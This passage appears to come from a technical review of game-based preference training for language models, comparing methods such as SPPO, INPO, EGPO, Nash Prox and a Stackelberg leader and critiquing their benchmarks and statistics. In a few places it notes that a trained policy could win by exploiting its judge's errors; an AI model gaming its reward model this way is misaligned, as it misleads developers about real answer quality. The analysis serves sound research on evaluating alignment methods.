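| Wrong among those with high disagreement | about 44% | 29.7% |

Training more than doubled the number of high-disagreement errors per generated comparison, but human labels usually cost more than generated text. A developer would find more errors per label by generating many comparisons with the untrained models and sending annotators only those with high disagreement. The trained pair's errors might still be more useful for retraining the preference model, but Formenti and colleagues haven't tested whether correcting them makes that model more reliable.

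### Constraints

Some requirements shouldn't be traded against helpfulness at all. A developer may want the most helpful policy whose average safety score stays above a threshold. Li and colleagues write this as a game:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of E_π[r(y) + λc(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r is the reward for helpfulness, and c is the safety score minus the threshold. The opponent picks the Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets the penalty for missing the threshold. If there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier.

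If the policy breaks the constraint, E_π c(y) is negative, and the opponent can make the payoff arbitrarily low by raising λ. The policy at a saddle point must therefore meet the constraint. A cap on λ would turn the constraint into an ordinary penalty, which a large enough gain in helpfulness could outweigh. Even without a cap, the constraint covers only the average, so a policy that scores 1 above the threshold on 90% of prompts and 9 below it on the rest still meets it.

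The standard primal-dual method takes a gradient step for each player, so the multiplier λ rises while the policy is unsafe and falls while it is safer than required. These steps can circle the solution, as in the game with two numbers. The KL penalty pulls the policy inwards, but λ has no similar pull because the payoff is linear in λ.

Li and colleagues show this with two responses. The first has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The policy may therefore give the first response at most 30% of the time, which is how often the reference policy already gives it. With β = 0.05 and both step sizes at 0.6, the plain method moves away from the solution. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that simultaneous plain steps would converge if the multiplier's step size were below about 0.24. With β = 0.01, that limit would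 fall to about 0.05.

The optimistic method allows larger steps. Each round, it computes a trial policy from the previous trial multipliers, and trial multipliers from the previous trial policy. It then goes back to the policy and multipliers it had at the start of the round, and updates the policy using the new trial multipliers and the multipliers using the new trial policy. If the updates are exact and some policy meets every constraint with a margin, the last policy and multipliers converge to the solution at a linear rate.

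For policies with general parameters, the theorem guarantees only that they end up near the solution. The distance depends partly on the smallest probability the policy assigns to any response, which is tiny for a language model.

Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, with one model scoring helpfulness and another scoring safety. In this version, only the multiplier's update was optimistic, while the policy took ordinary PPO steps. The optimistic method met the safety constraint and scored higher than the plain method on both helpfulness and safety. But the researchers deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the plain method unstable. The result is good evidence that the optimistic method tolerates large steps, but a developer might do just as well with the plain method and smaller steps.

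## Do these methods train better language models?

A von Neumann winner is hard to beat by definition, but developers need to know whether training towards one produces better answers than simpler methods do. Researchers have tested this by training fairly small language models and having a judge, usually another model, compare their answers. The table lists results for methods in which one policy plays against another.

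| Method and source | Year | Starting model | Judge of the test | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO (Wu and colleagues) | 2024 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4-Turbo | 28.5% |
| SPPO (Wu and colleagues) | 2024 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4-Turbo | 38.8% |
| INPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 2024 | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4-Turbo | 42.6% |
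| INPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 2024 | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Arena-Hard | An older GPT-4 | 37.8% |
| EGPO (Zhou and colleagues) | 2025 | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | The training judge | MPO | 50.6–53.1% |
| Nash Prox (Tiapkin and colleagues) | 2025 | Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | Gemma-3-27B | Online DPO | 53.4% |
| Stackelberg leader (Formenti and colleagues) | 2026 | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Nash-MD-PG | 54.9% |

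COMAL has the largest reported margins over competing methods, but we can't use reported margins to rank the methods, because the judges and opponents differ. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues found that COMAL won more than 60.2% of comparisons against each competitor from one starting model, and more than 56.8% from another.

### Scores from 2024

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark in which a judge model compares a language model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on a fixed set of prompts. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers. Arena-Hard works similarly but has harder prompts.

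Wu and colleagues trained SPPO on 60,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. The judge in training was PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, roughly 20 times smaller than the models being trained. SPPO still raised the length-controlled win rate by more than 11 percentage points. Repeated rounds of DPO or IPO with the same judge tended to lower scores on other benchmarks, while SPPO's gains persisted. Repeated IPO also trains a policy on its own responses, so this result favours SPPO's loss over IPO's but doesn't show that games help in general.

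Zhang and colleagues report that INPO's scores were at least 27.7% higher, in relative terms, than those of earlier online methods, including SPPO. This puts the best earlier method at about 33% or lower on AlpacaEval 2.0. But SPPO reached 38.8% when it started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on human preferences. The starting model can therefore matter about as much as the algorithm. (A revised version of the INPO paper also adds a guarantee for the last policy, under the same assumption about log-ratios. This is the 1/T rate that Zhou and colleagues credit to INPO.)

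These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The judge preferred the answers of GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, to those of all three trained models. If we ignore the length correction, a rival that wins 57.4% of comparisons implies a duality gap of at least 0.15 under that judge. The models improved a lot but were still some way from a policy that no rival can beat.

### EGPO and the training judge

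Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on public preference datasets and used it as the judge. They fine-tuned a second copy on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and used it as both the starting model and the reference policy. They then trained the starting model separately with each of six algorithms for ten epochs (passes through the data) on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. They limited training responses to 64 tokens.

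For the test, the researchers sampled ten responses to each of 100 new prompts and averaged the judge's preference probabilities. For each algorithm, they picked the two checkpoints (versions saved after an epoch) with the highest win rates against the reference policy, then compared these checkpoints head to head.

| Algorithm | Best win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
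| EGPO | 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Ordinary mirror descent | 72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Online IPO | 66.8% | 64.8–66.2% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

EGPO also learned faster. After three epochs it beat the reference 74.4% of the time, a higher rate than any other method reached in ten. MPO stayed between 57% and 59% for six epochs and then jumped to 71.9% in the seventh, perhaps because it had replaced its reference policy. If training had stopped after six epochs, MPO would have come fifth out of six.

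EGPO's lead over MPO is small enough to be due to chance. If the 1,000 comparisons in each match were independent wins and losses, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. Averaging probabilities makes the true margin smaller, but drawing ten responses from each prompt makes it larger. The paper has no error bars for these win rates, and there was only one training run per algorithm. EGPO's lead over ordinary mirror descent is more convincing because it was larger and appeared in every epoch.

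Testing with the training judge is reasonable for comparing algorithms that solve a known game. The results are weaker evidence about answer quality, because a policy could win by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The experiment also compared only methods for preference games, so it can show which of them worked best with that judge, but not whether a developer should use a game instead of online DPO.

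### Nash Prox and a separate judge

Tiapkin and colleagues included online DPO in their experiment, which trains on fresh comparisons but assumes the Bradley-Terry model. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on example conversations and then trained it with each method on about 80,200 prompts. A preference model with 2 billion parameters compared the responses during training, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, did so for the test.

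They asked the test judge to compare each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and discarded the pair if its choice changed. The table shows how often the row's model won the remaining comparisons:

| | Fine-tuned model | Online DPO | Online IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3% | – | 52.8% |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | 47.2% | – |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 53.4% | 56.3% |

The 99.9% intervals for the comparisons between trained models are about ±1.7 percentage points, so chance differences between judgements would not explain the size of Nash Prox's leads. However, the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Running the same algorithm again with different random samples would produce a somewhat different model.

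The judge changed its choice in about 40% of comparisons. If we count these as ties, Nash Prox's win rate against online DPO falls from 53.4% to about 52.1%. The true figure is probably lower still, because the 40% average includes the lopsided matches against the fine-tuned model, where the judge was likely more consistent.

The tuning may also have favoured Nash Prox. Tiapkin and colleagues tried three learning rates and three values of β for every method, and three schedules for Nash Prox's target network. A full search would cover 27 versions of Nash Prox and nine of each competitor, so Nash Prox had more chances to produce a lucky result. They chose the best version of each method using the same 27-billion-parameter judge as in the final test.

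The chosen version of Nash Prox also used a smaller β (0.001) than the other two (0.01), although it has a second penalty that keeps it close to its target network. The models may therefore have moved different distances from the starting model. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing policies at the same KL divergence.

### Does the gain come from the game or the online data?

Online DPO is a useful control because it trains on the policy's own responses without trying to solve the preference game. In the Nash Prox experiment, it beat the fine-tuned model 93.3% of the time. That is a lead of 2.6 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, while Nash Prox's lead over online DPO is 0.14 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from something the methods share, probably the online comparisons.

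Online IPO, which is equivalent to self-play in the regularised game, did worse than online DPO. So, at least with these settings, training towards the game's solution wasn't enough to beat a method that assumes preferences come from scores. Nash Prox's advantage over online IPO came from the extra penalty for moving away from its target network, or from the better tuning that penalty made possible.

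If cycles are rare among good responses, we would expect a small difference between the game and a score model. A test that averages over ordinary prompts may contain few cycles.

The EGPO experiment tests the look-ahead step more cleanly. EGPO and ordinary mirror descent used the same loss, judge and sampling settings, but only EGPO took a trial step before each update. EGPO's best win rate against the reference was 4.6 percentage points higher than mirror descent's.

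Other choices mattered just as much. Online IPO reached 66.8% when it drew pairs from the current policy at ordinary temperature. Mirror descent, which Zhou and colleagues also implemented with an online IPO loss, drew more varied pairs and reached 72.8%. The two approaches have the same solution in theory, so the 6-point gap probably comes from how they collected and used their samples.

The largest gap was between two versions of Nash-MD. The one with an online IPO loss reached 72.9%, while Nash-MD-PG, which uses policy gradients, reached 55.2%. Zhou and colleagues also found a bug in TRL, a popular training library. In version 0.13.0, the Nash-MD trainer sampled from the wrong policy when developers trained small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues fixed the bug for their own runs, but a bug like this could make a baseline in another experiment look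 worse than it is.

Formenti and colleagues tested more directly whether a learning opponent helps, using a game whose reward was disagreement among preference models. They trained one follower against a learning leader and another against a frozen leader. They evaluated both followers on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a length limit. The follower trained against the learning leader satisfied all the instructions in 35.1% of 541 prompts, compared with 28.3% for the one trained against the frozen leader. This fits the concern that a follower can just learn a fixed leader's quirks, but the result may not carry over to preference games, which use a different reward.

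### What does it cost to drop the score assumption?

A game can represent cycles, but it needs a judge that can represent them too. Formenti and colleagues show that such a judge can be harder to learn. In their example, n people compare each pair of K responses, and their preferences follow scores. One estimator learns every pair separately, while the other combines all the comparisons to estimate one score per response.

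With 50 responses and 100 judgements per pair, the formulas guarantee, with 95% probability, that every estimated preference is within 23 percentage points of the truth for the first method and within 5.5 points for the second. The ratio between these bounds grows roughly as the square root of the number of responses. A policy can exploit such errors during training, so the first method may give worse results even though its more flexible judge makes weaker assumptions.

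This example favours scores because it assumes that they fit. If preferences are cyclic, the second estimator has an error that more data can't remove. A neural preference model can also apply what it learns from one response to similar ones, so it doesn't learn each pair separately. The INPO paper cites experiments in which Bradley-Terry reward models were correct about 70% of the time and preference models did clearly better. The choice probably depends on how much data a developer has and how often preferences depart from scores.

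### A Stackelberg leader against a Nash-trained policy

In October 2026, Formenti and colleagues compared three policies trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the same 2,000 prompts. They trained one with Nash-MD-PG, one as the leader in a Stackelberg preference game, and one as the leader in their own disagreement game. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then compared the policies' answers to 500 new prompts, judging each pair 11 times.

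The judge preferred the Stackelberg leader to the Nash-trained policy 54.9% of the time. With 500 prompts, the 95% margin of error is at most about 4.4 percentage points, so the two models are probably not tied. But the Nash policy was trained with Nash-MD-PG, which was the weakest method in the EGPO experiment, far behind the other version of Nash-MD. The Stackelberg leader may have won because this implementation of Nash learning was poor.

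The third policy makes the result harder to interpret. It was rewarded for avoiding disagreement among preference models, never for winning comparisons, but it still beat the Nash-MD-PG policy 54.9% of the time and the Stackelberg leader 50.7% of the time. A policy could therefore get the same advantage over Nash-MD-PG without solving a preference game. The Nash-MD-PG policy and the Stackelberg leader had only 63 updates each, which may have been too few for their objectives to make much difference.

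The Nash-trained policy lost to both leaders, so it wasn't a von Neumann winner for this judge. The regularised solution can also lose to policies further from the reference policy, but Formenti and colleagues' table of win rates doesn't show how far each policy moved from it.

### Did the tests contain preference cycles?

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, all the matches between different algorithms agree with a single ranking, from best to worst: EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, mirror descent, online IPO, Nash-MD-PG and the reference policy. They describe their judge's preferences as non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD head to head but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference. These results don't form a cycle, since both methods beat the reference.

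The pattern does appear against other opponents. Nash-MD beat online IPO in 60.2–61.5% of comparisons, while MPO beat it in 57.2–59.2%. Against Nash-MD-PG, Nash-MD won 70.0–71.2% and MPO won 66.8–68.9%. Yet MPO beat Nash-MD in 50.8–53.6% of comparisons. MPO was therefore better against strong opponents and worse against weak ones, although some of these differences are small enough to be noise.

A Bradley-Terry judge could produce the same pattern. Suppose the reference's responses always score 0 and policy N's always score 1, while policy M's score 1.5 on 80% of prompts and −1 on the rest. Then N beats the reference 73.1% of the time and M beats it 70.8% of the time, but M beats N 52.2% of the time. M is slightly better than N on most prompts and much worse on the rest, and those bad responses lower its win rate more against the reference than against N. Win rates between policies average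 over many prompts, so they can look inconsistent even when every individual preference follows a score.

A better test would take several responses to the same prompt, compare every pair many times, and count the cycles. If game-based methods helped mainly on prompts with cycles, that would be good evidence that they help for the reason the theory gives. Average win rates over all prompts can't show this.

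### Judges that share a bias

Testing with a separate judge reduces the risk that a policy wins by exploiting errors in its training judge, but the two judges may make similar mistakes. In the Nash Prox experiment, the policy, the training judge and the test judge were all Gemma models. The two judges may favor similar styles or lengths, in which case the test would reward the same features as the training. Human ratings, or a judge from another model family, would be a stronger check.

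A judge's random errors pull win rates towards 50%. In Formenti and colleagues' experiments, the average prediction of five preference models disagreed with a stronger judge on 24.3% of comparisons. If a test judge made random errors that often, a true win rate of 56.7% would be measured as 53.4%. The real margin can therefore be larger than the measured one, whereas a bias towards one method's style can produce a margin where there is no real difference.

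One example shows why the choice of judge matters. The prompt asked how many packs of utensils someone must buy to get 50 spoons, if each pack contains 30 items split equally between knives, forks and spoons. One trained model reached the correct answer, five, through muddled reasoning, while the other gave a short, tidy, wrong answer, 17. A judge that favors good presentation may pick the wrong answer, and the result would be recorded as an ordinary win.

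These tests mostly don't measure human preferences. When a model is the judge, its preferences define the game. This is fine for studying algorithms, but an improvement matters to users only if the judge's preferences resemble theirs.

### Compute and scale

EGPO's loss needs two calls to the judge for each pair of responses, while online IPO needs only one, so EGPO uses twice as many calls over the same number of epochs. If people supply the comparisons, a developer might prefer to spend the same money training online IPO on twice as many prompts.

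Nash Prox took about 11 hours on two A100s, with a third running the judge, or roughly 33 GPU-hours. Tiapkin and colleagues left out EGPO and Nash-MD because they estimated that running them would take about thirty times as much compute. As a result, we have no language-model comparison between Nash Prox and EGPO, even though each came first in its own experiment.

The models in the first table have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the rankings would hold for much larger ones. A stronger policy might produce fewer bad responses, so more of the comparisons would be close ones, where cycles could matter. It might also exploit a small judge more effectively, or write answers that the judge can't tell apart, in which case the comparisons would contain little information. SPPO's success with a tiny judge shows that the judge can be much smaller than the policy, but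 this evidence covers only models from 2023 and 2024.

The theory is about the strongest possible opponent, but these experiments used only a few existing ones. A closer test would freeze each finished model, train a new opponent to beat it, and compare how often those opponents win. The best possible opponent might win even more often, but a model that lost 70% of its matches to an opponent trained this way would be far from the solution of the game, even if it won 53% of its matches against other methods.
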